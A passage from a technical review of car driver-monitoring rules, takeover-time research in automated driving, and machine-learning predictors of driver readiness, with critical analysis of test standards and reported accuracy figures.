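The zone leaves out some dangerous places to look. Turning more than 55 degrees to either side doesn't count, and neither does looking anywhere within 10 degrees of the windscreen or windows. Because the rule defines these areas by angle, it treats a phone held up in front of the windscreen the same as the road behind it. Ford's software made this mistake with the phone in the NTSB's test.

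For approval, at least one test driver looks at up to 14 points in the car, such as each knee, the gear lever and the centre screen, at a lower and a higher speed. By default, this driver has no glasses, hat, mask or beard. If the system misses a look, the laboratory repeats the test with a different distracted action, and the system fails only if it misses both repeats. A system that randomly missed one look in five would fail a given check less than 1% of the time and pass all 28 checks about 80% of the time. A system that missed half of all looks would almost certainly fail, so the test does exclude very poor systems.

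A driver monitor's failures usually follow a pattern. If its camera can't see through a certain pair of glasses, it will miss nearly every look by the person wearing them, and testing it on a driver without glasses won't reveal the problem. The manufacturer has to provide evidence from a representative group of drivers, but the rule doesn't set a minimum detection rate for that evidence.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 13.7.2023* (2023), the main text of the distraction rule, states that it covers only long visual distraction. The Commission plans to adopt further requirements by July 2027, including on repeated short looks and mental distraction.

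### Euro NCAP's stricter tests

Euro NCAP gives points for detecting repeated short looks away from the road. The July 2026 version of its *Driver Engagement Protocol* defines this kind of distraction as looking away for a total of 10 seconds within 30 seconds, though manufacturers may propose another method. A driver who repeatedly looked down for 3 seconds and up for 1 second would reach that total after 13 seconds, unless the car reset the count after a 1-second glance at the road. A single long look away, including one at a passenger's face or out of a side window, should trigger a warning after 3 to 4 seconds.

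Phone use is scored separately. The harder category includes phones held high on the steering wheel or in front of the windscreen, but excludes the central area directly ahead of the driver. The test therefore doesn't cover a phone held exactly in line with the road, which is the hardest position for a gaze camera.

For tiredness, the protocol separates four states:

- drowsiness, meaning above level 7 on the Karolinska scale;
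- microsleep, with the eyes closed for 1 to 2 seconds;
- sleep, with the eyes closed for at least 3 seconds;
- an unresponsive driver, whose eyes stay closed for at least 6 seconds or who doesn't look back at the road within 3 seconds of a distraction warning.

The system must work for drivers aged about 16 to 80, with all skin tones and a wide range of eye openings, including those with beards or face masks, and in light from near darkness to bright sun. If dark sunglasses or a hat stops it working, the car must tell the driver within 10 seconds. These requirements cover a much wider range of drivers than the EU's distraction rule, which uses a clean-shaven test driver.

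In the track tests, drivers act out the distractions and close their eyes on purpose while wearing a randomly chosen accessory that might block the camera. Drivers can't act out level 8 sleepiness in the same way, so Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) relies mainly on a dossier from the manufacturer for drowsiness, although Euro NCAP may investigate further.

Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Dossier Guidance* (2025) suggests what the results in that dossier should look like. The figures are guidance, not pass marks.

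| Driver's state | Share detected | False alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Single long look away | 80%, or 60% for eye-only looks at mirrors and instruments | One in 20 hours |
| Repeated short looks or phone use | 60% | One in 20 hours |
| Drowsiness | 40% | One in 2 hours |
| Microsleep | 40% | One in 100 hours |
| Sleep | 40% | One in 200 hours |
| Unresponsive driver | 60% | One in 1,000 hours |

A system could miss 60% of sleeping drivers and still match the guidance, even though closed eyes should be among the easiest signs for a camera to detect. Real sleepers may slump out of the camera's view or keep their eyes partly open, which a test driver who holds their head level does not reproduce.

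The false-alert figures for the most serious states are also hard to verify. The guidance suggests 60 to 200 hours of ordinary driving as evidence. If a system gives no false sleep alerts in 200 hours, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as one in 67 hours, three times the suggested rate. To show with 95% confidence that a system falsely reports an unresponsive driver no more than once in 1,000 hours, a manufacturer would need about 3,000 hours without such a false alert.

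### Published results from studies with drivers

Published studies report much better results than the legal minimum. Deans and colleagues summarise a 2022 review by Albadawi and colleagues, in which camera systems detected drowsiness with 72% to nearly 100% accuracy. Systems that measured body signals, such as those from the brain or heart, were 70% to 97% accurate. Some systems based on the car's movements were only 62% accurate, while combinations of methods reached 79% to 99%.

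These figures can't be compared directly with the 40% pass mark. Accuracy is the share of all judgments that are correct, including correct judgments that a driver is alert. If a driver is drowsy for 5% of a trip, a system that never gives a warning is 95% accurate but has a sensitivity of zero. Most of the studies also took place in laboratories, their methods and data differed, and many relied on artificial behaviour, such as people pretending to yawn.

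China's voluntary national standard requires a detection rate and accuracy of at least 95%, compared with 40% in Europe. The higher figure does not necessarily make it stricter, because the Chinese test uses a robot in a parked car. The robot has a movable head, eyes and mouth, and it closes its eyes, yawns or holds a phone. It can repeat the same movement exactly, which makes it good for comparing cameras. Because the robot cannot be sleepy, the test measures whether software recognises certain behaviours, not whether those behaviours reveal a drowsy driver.

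Deans and colleagues found no published evaluation that used a standard method to test the monitors on the market. Manufacturers hold most of the data, including results from the participant tests that European law requires. The suppliers Deans and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whether fatigue or distraction is easier to detect. Most considered visual distraction the more mature field, but one thought that detecting fatigue from eye closure was highly robust.

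Evidence that monitors reduce crashes is also missing. Seeing Machines, which makes a monitor for commercial fleets, claims it reduces fatigue-related events by 93%, but does not explain how it counted them. Its system also sends recordings to human analysts, who can alert the driver's employer, so even a correct figure would not apply to an ordinary car. In a memorandum on the distraction rule, the UK government said the warnings should discourage phone use but their overall effect was difficult to establish.

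### When the car does the steering

Steering patterns reveal drowsiness only while the driver is steering. At Level 2, the car makes the small corrections that keep it in its lane, so its path can be smooth even while the driver is asleep. A system that looks for uneven steering would then classify the driver as alert. A 2024 technology review for NHTSA by Prendez and colleagues, which Deans and colleagues cite, therefore concluded that steering is not a suitable sign of drowsiness at Level 2.

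Supervising a car is monotonous, so this removes a signal just when drowsiness becomes harder to resist. The European drowsiness rule doesn't solve the problem, because it lets manufacturers define when the drowsiness system switches off. The distraction warning may also switch off while a Level 2 system is active, if that system has an "appropriate" driver monitor of its own.

Sensors in the steering wheel can detect hands, but hands resting on the wheel don't show that the driver is awake. Drivers have also fooled some of these sensors by hanging weights on the wheel. The camera is therefore the main source of information about whether a Level 2 driver is asleep.

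Euro NCAP's protocol describes what a car could do if its driver falls asleep. After the driver's eyes have been closed for 3 seconds, the car gives an urgent warning. After 6 seconds, it treats the driver as unresponsive and gives a further warning. No more than 5 seconds after that warning begins, it starts an emergency function that keeps the car in its lane and slows it to a safe stop or below 10 km/h. At 130 km/h, the car covers about 400 metres in those 11 seconds and has to handle the road without the driver. Manufacturers that leave out the emergency function lose only 2 points.

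The protocol also lets a car respond to a sleeping driver by switching on speed control and lane centring. This makes sense in an emergency, because even limited automation is probably better than nobody steering, but it does not justify letting the driver stay asleep.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US organisation that rates cars for consumers, focuses on whether drivers can defeat a Level 2 car's safeguards. According to Deans and colleagues, its test drivers cover the camera or their face, look away with and without turning their head, keep their hands busy and attach a weight to the wheel. They check for alerts within about 10 to 15 seconds and for further action by about 35 seconds. Those times are much longer than the European limits for looking down, but the European approval tests don't include trying to fool the system with a weight.

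Mind wandering is harder to detect than sleep. Someone planning dinner may sit upright, keep their eyes open and look straight at the road, just as an attentive driver does. Prendez and colleagues note that gaze tracking can't detect this, or tell when a driver looks at a hazard without taking it in. Drivers who are deep in thought may check their mirrors less and stare more at the centre of the road, but attentive drivers may also do this on an empty motorway. Researchers also lack a good measure to test monitors against, because asking drivers whether their minds were wandering interrupts their thoughts.

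This matters more at Level 2 than in ordinary driving. A driver who is steering has to respond to the road continually, and a lapse may show in the steering. When the car is steering, the driver's behaviour may not reveal a lapse until something goes wrong.

### Nuisance alerts and privacy

Many drivers dislike being told to watch the road, and repeated false alerts could lead them to ignore the system or switch it off. European law allows them to turn off both drowsiness and distraction warnings, although the warnings return on a later trip. A system that detects 40% of drowsy drivers is more useful than a more sensitive one that has been switched off. Deans and colleagues suggest that this is why Euro NCAP's guidance accepts low detection rates in exchange for few false alerts.

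That argument is sound if drivers switch off systems that give too many false alerts, which is plausible. But without figures on how many do, it's hard to know whether 40% is a good compromise. The argument is weaker for sleep, because an unnecessary alert every 100 hours instead of every 200 would hardly annoy anyone, and a driver whose sleep goes undetected could die.

Euro NCAP also checks for nuisance alerts on public roads. The test driver notes irrelevant warnings, and Euro NCAP can withhold points if these warnings make a feature seriously unacceptable to drivers. This check is less precise than a limit on false alerts per hour, but it can reveal problems that are missing from the manufacturer's own data.

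A car can also respond to distraction without disturbing the driver. Euro NCAP awards points to cars whose collision warnings or automatic brakes act at least 0.2 seconds earlier when the driver is looking away. At 110 km/h, that gains about 6 metres. If the monitor is wrong, the driver usually won't notice, because the change has no effect unless the car is at risk of a collision. Cars that do this may also turn off distraction warnings for the rest of the trip once the driver has acknowledged one. This should annoy drivers less, but it also means the car can stop warning a distracted driver to look up.

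The distraction rule allows cameras but forbids the system to identify the driver. Both European rules let the system record only the data it needs to function and require it to work as a "closed loop", which Deans and colleagues interpret to mean that data may not leave the car. As written, these privacy protections are strong, and stronger than those for fleet monitors that send video to analysts or employers.

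Privacy rules also make safety research harder. The NTSB relied on saved gaze records and pictures to find the flaws in Ford's monitor. If European manufacturers read the closed-loop requirement strictly, their cars may not keep such records. A car could save a short recording only after a serious crash and release it only to investigators, which would protect most of the driver's privacy and still let investigators check whether the monitor had been wrong.

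## How long drivers need to take back control

A driver monitor can estimate whether someone is awake and looking at the road, but not how long that person would need to resume driving. To measure takeover time, researchers mostly put volunteers in a driving simulator, give them something else to do and then ask them to take over.

*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025) describes a fairly typical experiment. Fifty-seven drivers sat in front of three screens showing a two-lane motorway with a speed limit of 100 km/h. While the simulated car drove itself, they did a memory task in which a blue box jumped from place to place. In the harder versions, they pressed a button when the box returned to where it had been one or two steps before. Between 30 and 60 seconds into the drive, three beeps and a message on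 the windscreen signalled that they should take over. The car was then 7 seconds from running into a crash ahead. The driver had to take control, change lanes to get past and switch the automation on again. Each driver did this nine times, in traffic that ranged from none to 20 vehicles per kilometre.

Other experiments use a phone conversation, a text or a video instead of the memory task. Seven seconds is a common time budget for distracted drivers, as Liang, Calvert and van Lint note in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2026), a review of 100 articles on takeovers.

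### When the clock stops

Takeover time starts at the request, and ISO defines its end as the start of manual driving. Liang, Calvert and van Lint say in their review that researchers interpret this end point in two ways. Some measure until the driver physically returns to the controls, for example by putting a hand on the wheel. Others measure until the first deliberate steering or braking, which usually means turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%. The review uses the second definition because drivers grasp the wheel almost by reflex, so the time to the first touch hardly varies between situations.

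The choice greatly affects the result. In *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving*, Pipkorn (2022) timed several steps of the same takeovers. The drivers were Volvo employees on a test track and on public roads, and a second driver hidden in the back seat simulated the automation.

| Step after the request | Average time | Slowest driver |
|---|---|---|
| First glance at the instrument cluster | 0.7 seconds | 6 to 7 seconds |
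| Hands on the wheel | 1.2 to 2.2 seconds | 8.7 seconds |
| Automation switched off | 2.9 to 4.1 seconds | 11.6 seconds |

On public roads, drivers took about 15 seconds to return to looking at the road as much as they did in ordinary driving. A researcher could therefore report much the same takeovers as lasting 2, 4 or 15 seconds. Part of the delay arose because the request appeared in the instrument cluster. Drivers looked there first after 72% of the requests, and about 5% switched off the automation without having looked ahead.

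Even the 15-second figure is based only on where the drivers looked, and a driver can look at the road or turn the wheel by 2 degrees without understanding the scene.

### The average and the slow tail

The largest collection of takeover times is in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average takeover times for different groups and conditions. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest came from an experiment by Politis and colleagues that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

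The 520 averages have a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds, which measures how much takeover times vary between conditions. A designer needs to know how much drivers vary under the same conditions, and the review by Liang, Calvert and van Lint lists results from individual experiments that show this. Körber and colleagues gave drivers 7 seconds to avoid a collision. The average takeover took between 2.4 and 3.7 seconds, depending on traffic, age and whether the driver was on the phone, with standard deviations of 0.9 to 1.4 seconds. Li and colleagues tested people who were reading and had no urgent reason to hurry. Younger drivers took 3.61 seconds on average and older drivers 4.33, with a standard deviation of about 1.8 seconds in each group.

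When a request isn't urgent, the time drivers need to take back control can vary widely. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) tested requests during normal motorway driving. The 26 participants, aged 20 to 52, drove a simulator at 70 mph, with and without another task (Claims Journal, 2017). They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control. The other task made them slower on average and spread their times further apart. The researchers advise designers to consider the whole range of times as well as the average (University of Southampton, *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety*, 2017).

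Takeover times have a long tail on the slow side, because people can respond only so quickly but there is almost no limit to how long they can take. Suppose nine drivers take 2 seconds each and a tenth driver takes 12. The average is 3 seconds. Allowing 7 seconds gives drivers more than twice the average, but one in ten still runs out of time.

Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with longer average takeover times also had larger standard deviations (a correlation of 0.82), so anything that lengthens the average takeover probably lengthens the slowest ones even more. But the researchers warn against using their figures to set a safe time budget, because crashes may depend on very rare cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep. The published averages also leave out drivers who never responded, which makes drivers as a group look faster than they are.

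### How many drivers a fixed budget would miss

The older drivers who were reading in the experiment by Li and colleagues took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84. The review doesn't give each driver's time, so to estimate how many such drivers would miss a budget of 7 seconds, we have to assume a shape for the distribution. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve, is suitable because it has a long tail of slow times. Zhang and colleagues also found that it fitted their 520 averages better than a bell curve did.

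The two parameters of the log-normal distribution follow from the published figures:

*σ*² = ln(1 + (1.84 / 4.33)²) ≈ 0.166, so *σ* ≈ 0.407

*μ* = ln(4.33) − *σ*²/2 ≈ 1.383

The share of drivers whose takeover time *D* exceeds the budget *B* is then

P(*D* > *B*) = 1 − Φ((ln *B* − *μ*) / *σ*),

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. For 7 seconds, the value in the brackets is 1.38, and about 8% of the drivers are too late.

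| Time budget | Too late, log-normal distribution | Too late, ordinary bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 29% | 36% |
| 7 seconds | 8.3% | 7.3% |
| 10 seconds | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| 15 seconds | 0.06% | Practically nobody |

The two curves give nearly the same share of late drivers at 7 seconds, but at 10 seconds the log-normal distribution gives about twelve times as many. Both have the same average and standard deviation, so knowing these two figures helps little in judging how safe a long time budget is. A designer would need data on the slowest drivers, and an experiment with a few dozen participants includes hardly any of them.

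These drivers were not in a hurry, so they would probably have been faster in an emergency. The older drivers in Körber's experiment were on the phone in dense traffic and had 7 seconds to take over. They took 3.56 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.10 seconds. By the same calculation, just under 1% of them would take over too late.

However, takeover time ends when the driver starts to steer or brake, and the car still needs time to get past the hazard. In another experiment, cited by Liang, Calvert and van Lint, drivers needed at least 4 seconds after taking over to keep collisions below a chosen rate. If the older readers needed the same margin, a 10-second budget would leave them 6 seconds to take over, and about 16% would be late. With a 15-second budget, 0.6% would be late. These percentages are only a rough guide because the 4 seconds come from a different experiment.

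### Tasks, traffic and tiredness

Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same study, which shows more clearly what makes takeovers faster or slower.

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|
| Device in the hand, compared with none | +1.33 seconds | More than five |
| Visual task without a handheld device, compared with no task | +0.29 seconds | More than five |
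| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 second | More than five |
| Eyes closed, compared with alert and without a task | +1.19 seconds | Five or fewer |
| Other traffic, compared with none | +0.49 seconds | Five or fewer |
| Driver can anticipate the request | −0.54 seconds | Five or fewer |
| Request with sound or vibration, compared with a purely visual one | −1.41 seconds | Five or fewer |

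Holding a device slows drivers much more than doing a visual task with their hands free. In an experiment that the researchers cite, drivers took longer to move their arms back to the controls than to notice and understand the request. The researchers conclude that drivers should not use handheld devices if a takeover might be urgent, and that a mounted display could be safer. A carmaker could support this rule fairly easily, since the car could show films or messages on its own screen and remove them when the driver has to take over.

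Drivers also take longer in dense traffic because they have more to check before acting. In Körber's experiment, dense traffic raised the average takeover time for younger drivers without a task from 2.58 to 3.52 seconds. Talking on the phone added less than 0.4 seconds at any traffic level. Drivers' age had no consistent effect across the studies. Zhang and colleagues suggest that older people may compensate for slower reactions by driving more cautiously and becoming less absorbed in other tasks.

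Liang, Kästle and colleagues found that drivers who were more aware of the situation responded faster, but the quality of the takeover depended more on spare capacity, meaning how far the driver's abilities exceeded the demands of the situation.

The evidence on tiredness is much more limited. Zhang and colleagues couldn't include drowsiness in their analysis because the studies often didn't record it. The 1.19 seconds for closed eyes is not a suitable allowance for sleep, because a volunteer with closed eyes may be wide awake, while someone woken from deep sleep can stay groggy for minutes. Wörle and colleagues studied takeovers after sleep. *Improving Driver Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, a University of Tsukuba dissertation (Yao, 2021), reports that takeovers were clearly worse after sleep than after wakefulness on a scale that rates how well the driver controls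 the situation.

A driver's tiredness also depends on the days before the test. In *Steering through Time*, Hakiminejad, Azimi and colleagues (2026) ran a pilot study with 38 people, most of whom wore a sensor wristband for a week and answered up to four short surveys a day. They then took over from the automation in a simulator to deal with an unexpected pedestrian or a crash scene. Thirty-five of them gave a total of 157 ratings of their sleep. Only about 15% of the variation in these ratings reflected lasting differences between people, and the rest was within the same person. Some of the variation within people is probably noise, but it suggests that one laboratory session is a poor guide to how rested a driver will be next week. The researchers did not test whether bad sleep made the takeovers slower.

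### Sudden failures and foreseen exits

A driver's performance also depends on what the car does after the request. Yao compared takeovers after a sudden system failure with takeovers at a foreseen exit from the ODD. Thirty-two drivers aged 21 to 35 played Tetris on a tablet while a simulated car drove at 80 km/h. Each driver encountered fog, a choice of route and a closed lane.

Half of the experiment simulated a failure, in which the automation switched off at the moment of the takeover request. In the other half, the car was leaving its operational design domain (ODD), and the automation kept driving until the driver took over or the time ran out. In both cases, the request came 7 seconds before the fog, junction or closed lane. The drivers therefore had the same distance to the event, but after a failure the car was not being steered until they responded.

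Drivers took over significantly faster after a failure, but they also steered worse, turning the wheel further and producing higher sideways acceleration. Their braking did not differ significantly. They were reacting in a hurry, so a designer who looked only at takeover time would wrongly conclude that drivers cope better with sudden failures.

Yao attributes the difference to drivers expecting to gain more from preparing calmly when the car is still driving, and nothing from waiting when it isn't. A simpler explanation for some of the sharper steering may be that a car without automation can drift for a second or two before the driver responds, and then needs a larger correction. In either case, an accurate forecast helps the driver much more if the automation keeps the car under control during the takeover than if it switches off as soon as it sends the request.

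The car can also create more time by slowing down. In a second experiment, Yao had the car brake lightly, by about 1.1 metres per second every second, from the moment of the request. The 16 drivers took over no faster, but they braked more gently and had more time left before the event. Sideways acceleration was also lower in the closed-lane scenario.

At 80 km/h, an event 7 seconds away is about 156 metres ahead. If the driver takes 3 seconds to respond and the car doesn't slow down, 4 seconds remain. If the car brakes gently during those 3 seconds, it is then 94 metres from the event and travelling at 68 km/h, which leaves 5 seconds. The driver gains a second without having to respond faster, much as in the dust-cloud example.

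### Whether drivers can have too much time

An earlier request gives slow drivers more time, but drivers also take longer when they have more time. Zhang and colleagues found that a longer time budget lengthened the average takeover by 1.35 seconds in the studies they compared. They distinguish between how quickly drivers can respond and how quickly they want to. Drivers with more time check the mirrors and adjust their seating position before they take the wheel, so a slow takeover after an early request can be a good sign.

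Drivers given more time to take over usually use only a small part of the extra time. In an experiment by Shahini and colleagues, doubling the budget from 5 to 10 seconds lengthened the average takeover from 2.05 to 2.60 seconds, which left about 4.5 of the 5 extra seconds for looking around and acting. In Pipkorn's test-track study, the request came either 9 or 18 seconds before a possible collision. Drivers took about equally long to switch off the automation in both cases, and those with the earlier request generally started to brake sooner.

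Liang, Calvert and van Lint nevertheless argue that a time budget can be too long. They propose that takeover quality follows an upside-down U, starting out poor when the budget is shorter than the time the driver needs, improving as the margin grows, and then gradually getting worse again. A driver who sees no reason for an early request may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. If the car always allows plenty of time, drivers may become complacent and less alert. Early requests also make people drive stretches of road that the car could have handled.

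These concerns are plausible, but nobody has measured the curve. The review proposes it and describes experiments that could test it. The researchers judge a takeover by comfort and efficiency as well as safety, and they expect safety to stay high after the peak. A time budget could therefore be too long for the driver's convenience without being dangerous.

The studies in the review also give little evidence of where the peak would be. Nine of those in its table of examples tested more than one budget, and six of the nine recommended the longest they had tried. Only one, by Wan and Wu, tested anything above 15 seconds. Wan and Wu tried budgets from 3 to 60 seconds and judged 10 seconds acceptable for a safe and efficient takeover. In an experiment by Yin and Pan, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15. There is decent evidence for giving drivers around 10 seconds instead of 5, but only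 weak evidence against giving them 20 or 30.

By the review's calculation, the recommended budgets exceeded the average takeover time of 2.65 seconds by 6 seconds, a large margin. Still, one figure is unlikely to suit every situation. Hua, Antona-Makoshi and Neurauter (2025), in *Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems*, say that no threshold for a safe takeover time is universally accepted. Ten seconds is often enough after an undemanding task, but a sudden obstacle, city traffic or a very absorbing task may require more. Liang, Calvert and van Lint therefore favour budgets that adapt to the driver and the situation, an approach the MEDIATOR project tried in a prototype.

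How far ahead the car can predict a hazard limits the time it can give the driver more firmly than the driver's patience does. When the car can predict a hazard only 2 or 3 seconds ahead, as with the collisions in the tests by Cheng and colleagues, it can't give the driver 10 or 20 seconds to take back control.

### From the simulator to the road

Nearly all of these figures come from simulators. Only 5 of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues collected used a real car. Simulators let researchers stage a crash without hurting anyone, but participants know they are safe and may feel less need to hurry. The direction of an effect, such as the delay from a handheld device, is more likely to carry over to real roads than its exact size in seconds.

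Other features of the experiments make drivers look better than they would be in everyday use. Participants have usually just learned how the system works and are expecting a request to take over. In the experiment by Liang, Kästle and colleagues, the request came within a minute, nine times in one session. Zhang's team found that drivers responded about a second faster the second time, and 92 of their 129 studies tested the same people under several conditions. An owner who hasn't had a request in months will respond more like a participant facing the first one.

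Practice can improve the quality of a takeover as well as its speed. In a third experiment with 45 drivers, Yao taught some of them to calm down, check the traffic and then take over smoothly. The training reduced excessive steering, and the drivers generally kept up their performance for a week.

Drivers can also make mistakes when switching off the automation. In one of Pipkorn's test-track experiments, all 17 drivers succeeded on the first attempt after 4.5 minutes of automated driving, but four needed a second attempt after 14 minutes. Researchers sometimes remove such errors from their data. Liang, Kästle and colleagues excluded 16 of 513 takeovers because the driver had taken control before the request or forgotten to press the switch. Excluding these cases is reasonable if the aim is to explain normal takeovers, but forgetting the switch would be a serious problem in a real car.

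Studies of real cars have found both faster and slower takeover times. Favarò and colleagues analysed 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, from which Liang, Calvert and van Lint calculate an average of 1.14 seconds, less than half the average in Zhang's collection. The difference may be due more to the drivers than to the use of simulators. The drivers in the manufacturers' reports were probably test drivers whose job was to watch the road, which would have let them respond faster than someone reading a book.

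Pipkorn's public-road experiment is closer to ordinary use. Thirty drivers chose their own activities while the car appeared to drive itself, and each received four requests to take back control during an hour's drive. All of them switched off the automation within 10 seconds.

In one test-track experiment, the car ahead changed lanes and revealed a stationary object. Every driver who had received a takeover request avoided it. Earlier simulator studies had found late responses and harsh manoeuvres after automated driving. Pipkorn thinks the timing of the request explains part of the difference. In many simulator studies, the request comes when the hazard appears, so drivers have to get back to the controls and avoid a collision at the same time. On the test track, it came several seconds before the object was visible.

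A similar test at Level 2 had a much worse result. Seventy-six drivers supervised a highly reliable system for 30 minutes and then met a stationary object in the same way, but without a request. Although they were looking at the road, 28% crashed. Those who crashed had expected the car to deal with the object. A takeover request therefore gives drivers time and also makes clear that they have to act, which the drivers who crashed had not realized from watching the road.

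These drivers all worked for Volvo, though not on automated driving, and a test leader sat in the car with them. In congested traffic in San Francisco, Rydström and colleagues tested people with no previous experience or training. These people also took over safely, but according to Pipkorn they needed significantly longer.

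## Predicting whether a particular driver is ready

Experiments on takeover time describe groups of people, but a car hands over control to one driver in a particular state. If the car could predict that this driver will need longer than most, it could request a takeover earlier, or stop instead of handing over. Researchers are training software to make this prediction from cabin video, heart rate, sweat and brain activity. Some of this software is right more than 90% of the time in tests, but those tests often don't measure whether the driver would take over safely.

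### How ISO defines readiness

ISO's *Road vehicles — Driver readiness and intervention management* (2025) defines readiness as the driver's current ability to safely take on some or all of the driving while using automation. Readiness has three parts. Availability means the driver is alert, receptive and physically able to act. Engagement means the driver is doing their remaining share of the work, which at Level 2 is watching the road and responding to it. Intention to intervene is whether the driver will decide to act.

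Intention is the hardest part to observe. ISO's example is evidently the Volvo experiment in which some drivers crashed because they trusted the car to avoid an obstacle. They had their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, so a camera-based system would probably have classified them all as ready.

ISO limits this first part of the specification to Level 2 and sets no technical requirements, so a product can't pass or fail it. The overall definition would also suit Level 3, but engagement would not, because a Level 3 driver is allowed to read a book.

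### Driver-Net's three cameras

Rezaei and Azarmi (2025) built *Driver-Net*, a neural network that classifies drivers as ready or not ready from cabin video. To build it, they recorded 30 licensed drivers in a real Jaguar inside the University of Leeds driving simulator. The drivers sometimes drove and sometimes let the car drive, and at times they used a tablet, texted or took phone calls. One camera filmed the face, another the whole body from the passenger's side, and a third the hands from over the shoulder.

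The researchers selected 540 clips of 10 to 25 seconds, each with all three views, for a total of 1,620 videos. Two experts reviewed the footage and judged whether, in the last frame, the driver was ready for a takeover request issued about two seconds earlier. The network uses only the final 1.6 seconds of each clip, which come after the request. Its prediction therefore arrives too late to help the car decide whether to send a request, but it could help the car choose between giving up control and beginning a minimal risk manoeuvre.

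Rezaei and Azarmi trained the network on 1,222 of the videos and tested it on the other 398.

| Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Head angles | 43.2% |
| Hand positions | 69.3% |
| Body posture | 71.1% |
| Head, hands and posture | 86.9% |
| Images from all three cameras | 88.0% |
| All of the above | 95.1% |

In a further test, they split the whole collection into five parts and tested on each in turn, which gave 95.4%. The paper's summary reports an accuracy of up to 95.8%, but its tables list that number as precision (the share of predictions of a given kind that are correct).

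### What an accuracy figure hides

Most of the drivers in the test videos were not ready. Rezaei and Azarmi report 654 "ready" and 966 "not ready" labels in total, and a training set that was 50.16% "ready". That leaves 41 "ready" and 357 "not ready" videos for the test. A program that always answered "not ready" would have scored 89.7%, better than every row of the table except the last.

An accuracy of 95.1% means about 20 errors. If all of them were ready drivers rated unready, the network missed about half of the ready drivers, and a car relying on it would often stop for no reason. If all of them were unready drivers rated ready, about a third of the "ready" ratings were wrong, which is far more dangerous. Rezaei and Azarmi don't report how many errors were of each kind. Their five-part test, which scored 95.4%, is more convincing because only 60% of the whole collection is "not ready",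 so always answering "not ready" would score only 60%.

The same problem can affect other predictors. *Predicting takeover performance* reports an accuracy of 84.3% but an F1-score of only 64.0%. The F1-score combines the share of actual cases a model identifies with the share of its identifications that are correct. A gap this wide suggests that the model did much worse on one class of takeovers than on the other.

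Accuracy also depends on whether the test drivers appear in the training data. Rezaei and Azarmi describe strong generalisation across drivers, but they don't say whether they kept all of each driver's videos in the same set. With about 18 clips per driver, a random split would put nearly everyone in both sets, and the network could learn how each person sits. The set sizes, 1,222 and 398, are not divisible by three, which suggests that even the three views of a single clip were not always kept together.

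Gül, Singh and Naik (2026), in *MultiMental-IAS*, recorded 23 people in a simulator in six states, including distracted, stressed and drowsy, which the participants partly acted out. Models that combined several kinds of data reached an average F1-score of 0.94 when they had trained on earlier parts of the same recordings. For drivers the models had never seen, the best combination scored 0.485, which is well above the 0.17 or so expected from guessing but far too low to rely on for a handover.

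The simulated drive took place at night in 28 of the 30 drowsy recordings and in no other recordings. A model with access to the lighting data could therefore appear to detect drowsiness when it was only detecting darkness. Gül and colleagues kept the lighting data out of their main tests, though a cabin camera might still pick up the darker scene.

One response is to train a separate model for each driver. *Human-Centered Non-Intrusive Driver State Modeling Using Personalized Physiological Signals* (Puertas-Ramirez, Fernandez-Matellan et al., 2026) tested this with four men who wore a sensor wristband in a Level 2 Toyota Prius on public highways. Personal models sorted the drivers' awareness into four levels with 92.68% accuracy, compared with 54% for models trained on several drivers.

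The difference between people is probably real, but the 92.68% is probably too high. The researchers cut the signals into 30-second windows that started 3 seconds apart, then assigned the windows at random to training, validation and testing. Neighbouring windows share 27 of their 30 seconds. With 70% of the windows used for training, about nine in ten test windows had an immediate neighbour in the training set. A separate drive would have been a much harder test. A personal model also has no data on someone who borrows the car, and an owner who gets a takeover request every few months would provide very few examples of real takeovers.

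### Choosing the right answer to learn from

Even a classifier that matched the Leeds experts perfectly would predict only their opinion. The experts judged readiness from the driver's behaviour and situation in the video, and the network uses much the same signs, such as hands near the wheel and a head facing the road. Rezaei and Azarmi did not check whether the drivers rated ready then drove more safely than the others.

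In *Predicting takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, Du, Tilbury and colleagues used drivers' ratings of their own takeovers as the correct answers for their models. The best model used bodily signals and data on the driving environment, and was 70.2% accurate. These ratings at least concern the takeover itself, but a driver who never noticed a car in the blind spot may rate a bad takeover as good.

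Observers can also rate the takeover. In *EEG-based Prediction of Driver Takeover Performance*, 72 people each took over eight times in a simulator, and reviewers watched the videos and rated each takeover as high, medium or low quality. The study tested whether models could predict these ratings from brain activity recorded before the takeover request. ISO's *Road vehicles — Human performance and state in the context of automated driving* (2020) describes a finer scale by Naujoks and colleagues. Trained raters give 1 for a perfect takeover, 4 to 6 for driving errors such as late braking, 7 to 9 for endangering someone, and 10 for a collision or loss of control.

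Rating the outcome comes closest to measuring what matters for safety, but the rating also depends on how difficult the scene is. A half-asleep driver may get a 1 on a straight, empty road, while an alert driver who meets a sudden obstacle may get a 10. ISO notes that the same reaction can be good in one situation and bad in another. Swerving may avoid a crash, or cause one if there is a car alongside. A model trained on these ratings without information about the scene would attribute good ratings on easy roads to the driver's readiness.

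### Signals from the body

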